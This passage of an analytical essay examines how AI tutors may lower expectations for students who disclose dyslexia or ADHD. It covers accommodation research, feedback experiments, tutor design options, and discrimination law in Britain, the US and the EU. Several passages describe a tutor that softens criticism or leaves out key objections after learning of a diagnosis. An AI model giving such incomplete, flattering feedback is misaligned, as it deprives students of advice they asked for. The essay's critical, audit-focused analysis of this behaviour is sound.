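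The opposite mistake is to treat an accommodation as scaffolding, which is meant to be removed as the student improves. A tutor that withdrew text-to-speech because the student was doing well would be taking away the reason for the success. Similarly, a student who needs glasses still needs them after a good term.

There is less evidence for carefully adjusting help than the method's popularity suggests. In a well-known 1978 experiment, David Wood and colleagues taught young children to build a wooden pyramid. The children later did best on their own if their tutor had given more help after each failure and less after each success. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan in *What it takes to tutor* (2025). Their tutors followed the method about as accurately as the original tutors (68.9% of the time, compared with 70%), but the children they taught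 this way did no better on their own.

The failed replication is a reason not to assume that a tutor will teach more just because it adjusts its hints well, although puzzles for small children are very different from persuasive letters. Withdrawing help is still worthwhile, because no one, including the student, can tell whether the student has learned the skill until the tutor stops helping.

Students also see this risk. Pierrès and colleagues interviewed university students who have ADHD, and their coding scheme, set out in the *Research Protocol Disability Disclosure and AI Educational Technologies*, includes "not learning enough" among the risks the students saw in AI tutors.

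### Whether accommodations help disabled students more

A change in support can keep the standard the same and still be useless to the student, or give the student an unfair advantage over classmates. Researchers have mostly studied this with exams. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes the usual criterion, called the interaction hypothesis: a good accommodation raises the scores of students who need it but not those of other students. A weaker criterion, differential boost, requires only that students who need the accommodation gain more than others.

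The pooled evidence supports the weaker criterion. Vanchu-Orosco (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, combined 34 studies and found that accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.30 standard deviations and those of other students by 0.17. Among students with disabilities, changes to timing or scheduling had a larger effect (0.47) than changes to how questions were presented (0.22).

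Reviewers have become less confident about the benefits of extra time. An older review, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, called it a fairly consistent finding that extra time helped students with disabilities more than other students. NCEO's *Extended Time*, a 2026 summary from an American research centre on school testing, counts 11 studies with positive results, three with mixed results and 12 with no significant effect, and calls the research inconclusive. Such a count can understate an effect, because small studies often miss real effects. In NCEO's *Report 453*, eight of 13 recent studies of accommodations had fewer than 50 participants.

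Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of extra time and offer a better explanation for the disagreement. Most of the studies found some benefit, and students with disabilities usually gained more. But in several studies with very strict time limits, students without disabilities gained more. For example, if one student answers a question every minute and another every two minutes, giving both 60 minutes instead of 40 lets the first answer 20 more questions and the second only 10 more, provided the test has enough questions.

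| Length of test | Student's speed | Answered in 40 minutes | Answered in 60 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions | One minute each | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 questions | Two minutes each | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 questions | One minute each | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 questions | Two minutes each | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Extra time gives the slower student ten more answers on either test. It looks like a perfect accommodation on the shorter test, because the faster student has already finished, but like a failure on the longer one, where the faster student gains too. The students are the same in both cases, so the result of a differential boost study depends on the time limit as well as the students' needs.

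Extra time also can't make up for missing knowledge. Cuff and colleagues describe a study of fourth and fifth graders in which those with learning disabilities gained more than other students from extra time on mathematical problem solving, which involves a lot of reading and writing. They gained less than other students on plain computation, perhaps because some of them didn't know how to do the sums.

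The evidence on writing is thin. In another study in the review, students wrote first in 30 minutes and then over three days. The fifth graders did better with the extra time, but the eighth graders didn't. The eighth graders were about the age of the student with the letter, but only six of them had a learning disability.

Averages also hide large differences between students with the same diagnosis. In one study, the effects of extra time on students with learning disabilities ranged from large and negative to large and positive. NCEO mentions a group of eighth graders with ADHD in which fewer than half of those entitled to extra time on a mathematics test used it. In Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025), students with learning disabilities who already worked thoroughly benefited most, while others lost interest however long they had. A diagnosis is therefore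 a rough guide to which support to offer first, and a tutor has to watch how the student responds.

Fairness between students matters less in tutoring than in exams. Exams compare students, so giving only some of them a support that would help everyone distorts the comparison. A tutor can offer its supports to everyone. Cuff and colleagues recommend something similar for exams where speed isn't part of the skill, with time limits generous enough for students who don't get extra time to show what they can do.

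### Criticism that students will use

A tutor that holds to the standard will have to criticise, and the student will have to respond to the criticism. In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) describe how teachers soften or withhold criticism to protect students' feelings, especially when the students belong to a group stereotyped as less able. They add that students may take the criticism they do get as proof that the teacher thinks they are stupid.

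In *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), Black and white undergraduates wrote an essay and received detailed, mostly negative comments from a white reviewer. Some got only the criticism, some also got general praise, and the rest were also told that the reviewer had high standards and believed they could meet them. Adding praise did little for Black students, but they responded to the last version as positively as white students did. In later experiments, neither mentioning high standards nor assuring students they could meet them was enough on its own. These experiments measured students' motivation and whether they suspected bias, not whether their writing improved.

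Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested the idea in a school. Forty-four seventh graders, half Black and half white, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers criticised the drafts as they normally would, marking about eight spelling, punctuation or grammar errors in each. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting. In one, the teacher said they had made the comments because they had very high expectations and were confident the student could reach them. In the other, the teacher said only that the comments were feedback. The teachers didn't know which student got which note.

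Seven of the 11 Black students who received the high-expectations note revised their essays, compared with three of the 11 who received the other note. Among white students, nine with the high-expectations note and seven with the other note revised theirs. With groups this small, a gap as large as the one among Black students would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. That gap was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft.

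The next year, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new students, who were all required to revise. Among those who did, Black students averaged 11.5 out of 15 with the high-expectations note and 9.3 with the other note. White students averaged 12.1 and 11.6, respectively. Across both racial groups, students with the high-expectations note corrected about twice as many of the problems their teachers had marked (4.9 compared with 2.6).

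The effect was strongest among Black students who already distrusted the school. But neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between the note's effects on Black and white students overall. The note may help most students a little, or some students a lot.

*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) adapted the experiment for 94 undergraduates, who received either a high-expectations message or a neutral one, and did not reproduce the earlier findings. These students already trusted their instructors, which could explain the result, but the earlier studies may also have overestimated the effects. Kalkstein and colleagues have since turned the method into an online course and piloted it with 36 teachers. The pilot examined how the teachers responded to the course, so it can't show whether their students learned more.

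All of this research concerns race or general trust in teachers. A student with dyslexia might have the same doubt about what criticism means, particularly after years of having their work marked up, but that is an extrapolation.

"I know you can do this" could also seem empty from a program that says it to everybody. Yeager and colleagues had a similar concern about their note, and left out students with very low grades because they thought those students would find it insincere. The tutor can avoid seeming insincere by giving its reasons. It could tell the 14-year-old: "Your point about charities having to supervise unwilling helpers is a strong one. A letter this good should also answer the student who finds out they like the work only by trying it." This gives the student evidence for the assurance and includes the most important criticism. Nothing in it depends on a diagnosis, so the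 tutor can write to every student this way.

### What to tell the model

Students with ADHD mostly wanted practical things from an AI tutor. The interview protocol lists help with planning and concentration, clearer instructions, a special font, short summaries and tips for getting started. Those who were unsure about mentioning their ADHD set conditions, including that disclosure be voluntary, that the system be open about how it uses the information, and that they not be labelled or given special treatment. Some would let lecturers see the information only if it had no effect on their grades. The protocol doesn't give how many students held each view.

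The autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed were divided about the advice models gave when a user disclosed autism. One thought it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics", while another liked some of the details the models had added. A company that builds a tutor has to serve both kinds of user, and it can handle a diagnosis in at least three ways.

A filter can hide the diagnosis from the model by deleting "I have dyslexia" from the request. The two requests about community service then become identical, so the label can't lower the standard. The tutor still sees the whole letter, which is the best evidence about the argument. But the student probably included that sentence to get a more suitable reply. Without it, the tutor may spend the reply on spelling or treat "nesesary" as carelessness. The filter also leaves the misspellings in the letter, and it doesn't suit a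 student who wants help with an essay about having dyslexia.

The second design passes on only functional needs. Every student fills in a short form about what helps, such as short paragraphs or comments on the argument before the spelling. The tutor can act on the answers directly, and they are evidence about one student instead of a group. The form also works for students who have no diagnosis, including those whose families can't afford an assessment. But a 14-year-old may not know what would help, so students should be able to try different kinds of support and change their answers.

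Leaving out the diagnosis doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Wohn and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Disclosing autism changed the advice in 36 of them, while stating a trait such as poor social skills, instead of its opposite, changed it in 64. This comparison makes a larger effect more likely for traits, because a trait differs more from its opposite than a diagnosis does from no disclosure. Still, a form that replaced "autistic" with "bad with people" could make matters worse. Upadhyay and colleagues also found a case where a question about screen reader settings was enough to make a model leave the equations out of a later answer. A tutor should therefore be told what format the student wants, not how able the student is. For example, "Please use short paragraphs" is safer than "I find writing hard."

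The third design gives the model the diagnosis along with instructions such as these:

The tutor should use the diagnosis only to decide how to present its reply. It should point out the same problems in the student's argument, set work of the same difficulty and apply the same standard as it would without the diagnosis. If the student asks for an easier task, the tutor should explain which skill the easier task leaves out.

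This respects the student's decision to mention dyslexia and lets the tutor suggest supports the student may never have heard of. The main problem is that instructions may only partly work. When Gupta and Buryi told models not to advise hiding neurodivergent traits, more than half of that advice remained. The model might also overcorrect and become harsher with dyslexic students than with others. A student who sees only one reply can't tell whether the model followed the instructions.

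A company could combine the designs by splitting the work into two steps. In the first, the model reads the letter without the diagnosis and lists the problems worth raising, in order of importance. In the second, it uses that list and whatever the student has chosen to disclose to write the reply. The second step could still drop the unanswered objection, but software can check the reply against the list and send it back if a point is missing. This design requires an extra request per reply and the same audit as any other. For a writing tutor, it looks like the best of these options because the diagnosis can affect how the feedback is presented without affecting the judgement of the letter.

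Companies could also train the shift out of a model, for example by rewarding it for raising the same points in both versions of a paired request. But this could also penalize good adaptation, because a model that gave identical replies to both requests would score perfectly while ignoring what the student had said.

### What developers ask of their models

The published rules of two leading developers already discourage much of the behavior the audits found. In its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter people and to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, which include treating teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be diplomatic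 without becoming dishonest. It also distinguishes people who only want a task done from people who want to improve their own abilities, for whom relying on Claude may not be good.

A tutor that followed these rules would tell the 14-year-old about the missing objection rather than just write the paragraph. But the rules describe what the companies want, and only an audit can show whether a model behaves that way when a student mentions dyslexia. The rules are also general, so a model could follow them for most students and look good on average while breaking them for dyslexic students.

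Anthropic's constitution also forbids Claude to help companies discriminate illegally against users. That rule would apply if a company told its tutor to teach disabled students less. But a tutor that goes easy on a dyslexic student out of misplaced kindness isn't following an instruction it could refuse.

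## When different treatment becomes discrimination

A tutor that goes easy on a dyslexic student out of kindness can still discriminate, because much of discrimination law doesn't require ill will. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let women swim free from the age of 60 but men only from 65. The council wanted to help pensioners, and those were the state pension ages, but the House of Lords still ruled that this was sex discrimination.

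Britain's *Equality Act 2010* distinguishes three wrongs that could arise from an AI tutor's replies.

| Wrong | How it might happen | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination: treating a student worse because of a disability | The tutor leaves out the unanswered objection because the student mentioned dyslexia | None |
| Indirect discrimination: applying the same rule to everyone when it puts disabled students at a particular disadvantage | The tutor sets exercises on argument only after a letter with fewer than five misspellings | The rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
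| Failing to make a reasonable adjustment | The tutor ignores the mention of dyslexia and replies in long, dense paragraphs | The adjustment would not have been reasonable |

A tutor can therefore go wrong by simplifying its feedback because of a diagnosis, or by ignoring the diagnosis. Filtering out the diagnosis would reduce the first legal risk but increase the second. The Act doesn't require identical treatment, and a student without a disability can't complain merely because a disabled classmate gets better treatment.

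To decide whether treatment is directly discriminatory, a court compares the student with someone in the same circumstances, which for disability include the person's abilities. In the example of the letter about community service, the court would compare the student with one who argues and spells equally well but doesn't have dyslexia. Courts often have to imagine how such a person would have been treated, and a counterfactual audit comes close to showing it.

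### What American schools owe disabled students

American public schools must follow three federal laws on disability. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids discrimination "solely by reason of" disability in any program that receives federal money. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 applies a similar rule to state and local governments, but without the word "solely." The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) gives states money for special education, and in return schools must provide every eligible child with an appropriate education, set out in an IEP.

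In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE-1* (2017), the US Supreme Court decided how ambitious an IEP has to be. Endrew, a boy with autism, had plans that repeated much the same goals from year to year. His parents moved him to a private school, where he made much more progress, and asked the public school district to pay. A lower court refused because it thought a plan only had to offer barely more than trivial progress. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard. It said that a plan for a child in a regular classroom should usually aim for passing grades and promotion to the next grade, and that a plan for a child who can't realistically do that must still be "appropriately ambitious."

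This helps students whose plans set trivial goals, but it may not help the 14-year-old much. The Court refused to require opportunities substantially equal to those of other children. If the student passes English every year, the IEP may well be lawful even though the tutor never mentions objections. However, promotion to the next grade doesn't by itself prove that a plan is adequate.

The ruling matters more for AI-written plans. The Court described an IEP as "not a form document" and expects schools to be able to explain their decisions. A school would struggle to explain goals that software had chosen and nobody had checked against the child's needs.

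Students can also sue for discrimination under Section 504 and the ADA, but some courts used to make this especially hard in cases about education. A.J.T., a teenager with severe epilepsy, couldn't attend school before noon because of her seizures. Her Minnesota school district refused to teach her in the evening, so she got 4.25 hours of teaching a day while other students got 6.5. Lower courts rejected her discrimination claim because she hadn't shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment."

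The US Supreme Court unanimously removed this extra requirement in *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools, Independent School Dist. No. 279* (2025), so students have to meet only the standards that apply in other disability cases. In most federal appeals courts, a student who wants an order to change a school's practice doesn't have to prove intent to discriminate. To get damages, a student generally has to show at least deliberate indifference, meaning that the school disregarded a strong likelihood of violating the student's rights.

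A school would probably not meet the definition of deliberate indifference if it had no reason to suspect its tutor, but it would be in a much weaker position if it had read an audit showing that the tutor withheld criticism from dyslexic students and kept using the tutor unchanged.

The justices may still change these standards. Clarence Thomas, joined by Brett Kavanaugh, saw serious arguments that both laws cover only intentional discrimination, and was willing to consider them in a future case. If the Court accepted those arguments, students would find it very hard to sue over a shift that nobody had intended. Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the laws require only that the disability caused the exclusion. Stairs keep out wheelchair users even though architects rarely intend them to. A shift that a model picked up in training is closer to that example than to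 a teacher's deliberate hostility.

In November 2024, the US Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave 21 examples of how schools might break civil rights law by using AI. The Department has since rescinded the guidance. It was never binding, and rescinding it didn't change the laws it explained, but schools can no longer treat its examples as the Department's current position.

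One example resembles a tutor that sets easier and easier work. A boy with ADHD takes an adaptive test for a gifted program. He gets distracted and answers slowly, so the software gives him easier questions, and his low score reflects his ADHD rather than his ability. His teacher also denies him the extra time in his IEP. In another example, a school has AI write the 504 plans for all its students with diabetes. The plans are almost identical, and staff put them into effect without reviewing them.

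The Department wrote that it would have reason to investigate complaints about both, but it did not conclude that the schools had broken the law. None of the examples involved a tutor that softened its criticism after learning of a diagnosis.

### Standards and adjustments in Britain

British law sets out in detail how teachers can adjust a test for a student without changing what it tests. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol, had depression and social anxiety disorder. Part of her laboratory mark came from interviews about her experiments. She said nothing at the first one, and the university gave her 8 out of 20 based on her notebook alone. It discussed other ways of assessing her but continued to require the interviews and to mark her down. She took her own life in April 2018, aged 20, on the day of a laboratory presentation.

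In *University of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024), the High Court upheld an earlier ruling that the university had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, a physics student. Universities have no duty to adjust a competence standard, the level of ability a test measures, but they do have to consider adjusting how they measure it. Bristol argued that explaining experiments aloud was a core skill for a physicist and therefore part of the standard.

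The university's documents undermined this argument. Only one of the degree's 31 learning outcomes concerned speaking, and the university had not assigned it to this module. The trial judge had found that the interviews tested understanding, which a student could also show in other ways, such as by answering questions in writing.

The High Court judge recommended asking what ability a test measures, what level meets the standard, and which parts of the process are only ways of finding out whether someone meets it. These questions closely resemble the accommodation test in "Changing the support without lowering the standard". Under both approaches, extra time changes the standard only if the test measures speed.

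The exception for competence standards applies to universities and colleges, so it is only a guide to how a court might treat the 14-year-old's school. Even a university can face a challenge to the standard itself, and has to show that the standard is justified if it puts disabled students at a particular disadvantage.

The duty to make adjustments is also anticipatory, so universities and businesses that serve the public have to think about the barriers that people with different kinds of disability are likely to meet before anyone asks for help. They don't have to foresee every individual's needs, but dyslexia is common and many of its effects are well known. Bristol's lawyers said dyslexic students' needs might be more obvious than Abrahart's. A company that offers a tutor in Britain should therefore consider features such as reading aloud and shorter paragraphs before any student says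 they have dyslexia.

The Equality Act also forbids treating a disabled person unfavourably because of something that results from the disability, such as the misspelling "nesesary", unless the treatment is justified. The rule applies only if the school knew about the disability or could reasonably have been expected to. HEPI's *The importance of reasonable adjustments*, which gives the British equality regulator's view of the Abrahart judgment, advises that once one member of staff knows of a disability, the whole university counts as knowing.

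A student who mentions a diagnosis only to the school's AI tutor may not have told the school, because software isn't a member of staff. But if the school can read the conversations, or receives a summary of them, it would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known.

### The European AI Act and the UN convention

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, reproduces the four educational uses on the list:

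- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

A program that grades the letter for a school clearly evaluates learning outcomes. A school's tutor that uses its assessment of the letter to choose the next exercise probably does too, because the Act specifically includes evaluations used to steer learning. A tutor that only answers questions might not be evaluating learning outcomes.

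The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not systems that profile people. The European Commission applies the profiling rule to software that assigns children to schools using information about their families. A tutor that builds a record of a student's abilities and needs would probably also be profiling the student, so its developer couldn't rely on the exemption.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Schools will have duties too, including monitoring how the systems work. But a 2026 amendment postponed these requirements for educational systems until 2 December 2027, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The amendment also allows organizations to use sensitive data to detect bias. That could help auditors who test with real conversations,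 because they need to know which students have a diagnosis. In the meantime, each country's own discrimination laws still apply.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, sets a higher goal than American special education law. Article 24 requires governments to provide inclusive education that develops disabled people's abilities "to their fullest potential", with reasonable accommodation and individual support. The convention's definition of discrimination covers treatment with a discriminatory effect, whatever the treatment's purpose.

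A tutor that keeps praising letters with an obvious gap in the argument would be hard to reconcile with that goal, even if the student passes every class. But the convention binds governments, so a student would usually have to rely on national law to challenge a company. Britain and the European Union have ratified the convention, while the United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it.

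### Four ways the letter could be handled

Suppose first that a school uses software to grade the letter, and its records include the dyslexia diagnosis. Giving the argument a lower grade because of the diagnosis would be direct discrimination in Britain and very likely unlawful in an American public school. Software without access to the diagnosis could still lower the argument's grade because of the misspellings. The school would then have to justify that way of grading and explain why it hadn't assessed the argument separately from the spelling. Its defence would be stronger if the class was meant to learn spelling and spelling had its own grade.

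An inflated grade is harder to classify because it looks like better treatment but could keep the student from getting help that an accurate grade would have prompted.

If the school provides a tutor instead, and because of the diagnosis the tutor doesn't mention that the letter leaves an objection unanswered, the school might argue that a warm, encouraging reply isn't worse treatment. The student could answer that they asked how to improve the letter, and that a classmate with the same letter would have got more useful advice. The student's argument seems stronger, though a court might not consider a single missing comment serious enough. A pattern over a school year would be more persuasive. An American student with an IEP could also argue that such feedback keeps the plan from being appropriately ambitious.

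The student would still have to show that the pattern affected their own letter. Suppose an audit finds that the tutor mentions the most important gap in 90% of replies when it doesn't know the diagnosis and 60% when it does. The tutor then leaves out the gap for 40% of dyslexic students, but it would have done so for 10% anyway. If knowing the diagnosis never makes the tutor more likely to mention a gap, the diagnosis explains 30 of every 40 omissions, or 75%. The diagnosis is therefore more likely than not the reason a particular student didn't get the comment, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil cases.

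If the tutor mentioned the gap in 82% of replies when given the diagnosis, the diagnosis would explain only 8 of every 18 omissions, or 44%. The tutor would still treat dyslexic students worse as a group, but most of those who didn't get the comment wouldn't have gotten it without the diagnosis either. An order to fix the tutor would be more suitable here than damages for one student.

A student's legal protection varies most by country when they use a consumer chatbot at home. In Britain, a company that serves the public must not discriminate in providing its service and must make reasonable adjustments. In the United States, the IDEA and Title II of the ADA don't cover private companies, and Section 504 covers a company only if it receives federal money. Title III of the ADA covers many private businesses that serve the public, but federal courts disagree about whether it applies to services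 that exist only online. The European list of high-risk uses concerns systems intended for educational institutions, so a general assistant that a student uses for homework probably falls outside it.

The student might also ask for simpler language. A tutor that does as the student asks isn't treating them worse because of dyslexia, provided it would give the same answer to anyone who made the request. But if it also drops the objection, it has cut part of the argument, which the student didn't ask for, and the diagnosis may be the reason.

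Students may choose easier work at home, but a school can't rely on that choice indefinitely. It still has a duty to provide an appropriate education to a 14-year-old who prefers easy exercises.

### Who would be responsible

A school remains responsible for the education it provides even when it uses someone else's software. American regulations under Section 504 forbid schools to discriminate, whether directly or through contracts and licences. In the Department of Education's rescinded examples, the schools went wrong mainly by trusting the software and dismissing complaints. A principal who tells a parent that the tutor must be right because it is objective would make the same mistake.

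However, a school may not be able to find or fix an expectation shift on its own. It sees the tutor's replies but usually can't retrain the model, and the developer can change the model without telling the school. Schools could ask for audit results before buying a tutor, and require the developer by contract to repeat the audit after each major update. The contract could also settle who pays if a student sues, but this wouldn't remove the student's claim against the school.

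The developer's own legal responsibility is less clear. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications for employers. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. A student might make a similar argument about a company whose tutor takes over part of a teacher's work, but employment law has rules about agents that education law may not share.

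Responsibility is even more divided when a company builds a tutor on another company's model. The shift might come from the model's training, from the tutor company's instructions or from a diagnosis that the school added to the student's profile. An audit can separate these causes by testing the model alone, then adding the instructions, then adding the profile. Neither A.J.T.'s case nor Abrahart's involved AI, so they give little guidance on how a court would divide responsibility.

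### Why it would be wrong

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and some of their accounts condemn treatment that a court might never consider. Well-meant simplification is a hard case for all of these accounts. For example, a tutor praises a student's letter but withholds an objection because the student has dyslexia, and the student is pleased and never finds out.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination can be wrong because it fails to treat someone as an individual. Applied to the letter, the argument runs as follows:

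1. People are autonomous, which means that they shape their own lives through their choices.
2. Respecting someone's autonomy requires giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of what they have made of themselves, and not belittling their ability to make their own choices.
3. The letter is evidence of this kind, because the student chose a position and worked out reasons for it.
4. A tutor that leaves out the objection because of the dyslexia gives the letter too little weight.
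5. The tutor therefore fails to treat the student as an individual.

This account allows a tutor to use statistics. The tutor could make a slightly more cautious forecast because of a group average and still give the letter the weight it deserves. It also doesn't matter whether the student notices, because the fault is in how the tutor reached its reply. The tutor may also have belittled the student's ability to choose by deciding for the student that praise would be better than advice.

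The fourth step is hard to apply to a language model. If a model doesn't make judgements in the relevant sense, it can't disrespect anyone. The company's staff can, but they never read this letter or formed a view of this student. Their fault would be releasing a tutor without checking how it treats dyslexic students, which looks more like carelessness toward a group than a failure to see one person as an individual.

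Deborah Hellman's account avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them:

1. All people have equal moral worth.
2. It is wrong to demean people, which means treating them as having lower worth while having the power or status to put them down.
3. Whether an action demeans someone depends on what it means in its society, including how people have treated that group in the past. The intention behind it and the person's feelings don't settle the matter.
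4. Holding a dyslexic student to a lower standard treats the student as having lower worth.
5. Holding the student to a lower standard is therefore wrong.

The third premise deals with both the kind intention and the student's ignorance. The US Supreme Court recalled in Endrew's case that when Congress passed the law that became the IDEA, it believed most disabled children were either shut out of school or sitting idle in regular classrooms until they could drop out.

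The fourth premise is doubtful, though. Underestimating a student's writing is different from treating the student as inferior, and teachers expect weak essays from many students without thinking that those students matter less as people. A company that instructed its tutor to expect less of disabled students would come much closer to demeaning them, especially if schools required students to use the tutor. Leaving one comment out of a reply that any reader would find friendly probably doesn't demean the student.

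A simpler view, a version of which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), is that discrimination is wrong when it makes people worse off. This student is worse off, having lost the most useful advice about the letter and a chance to practise answering an objection. The harm may be greater because the student didn't notice the loss and so couldn't ask for what was missing.

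If someone else soon points out the objection, the second premise is false, and the harm account gives little reason to fault the tutor. Eidelson could still fault the tutor for giving too little weight to the student's work, and that verdict seems more convincing in this case.

The harm account can even favour the simplification. Suppose the student has had papers covered in red ink for years and would give up writing after one more criticism. Praise might then leave the student better off, at least for now. But the tutor can't tell this from the word "dyslexia", and it could ask whether the student wants to hear about the biggest problem now or later. Asking would protect a discouraged student without withholding the advice from other students with the same diagnosis.
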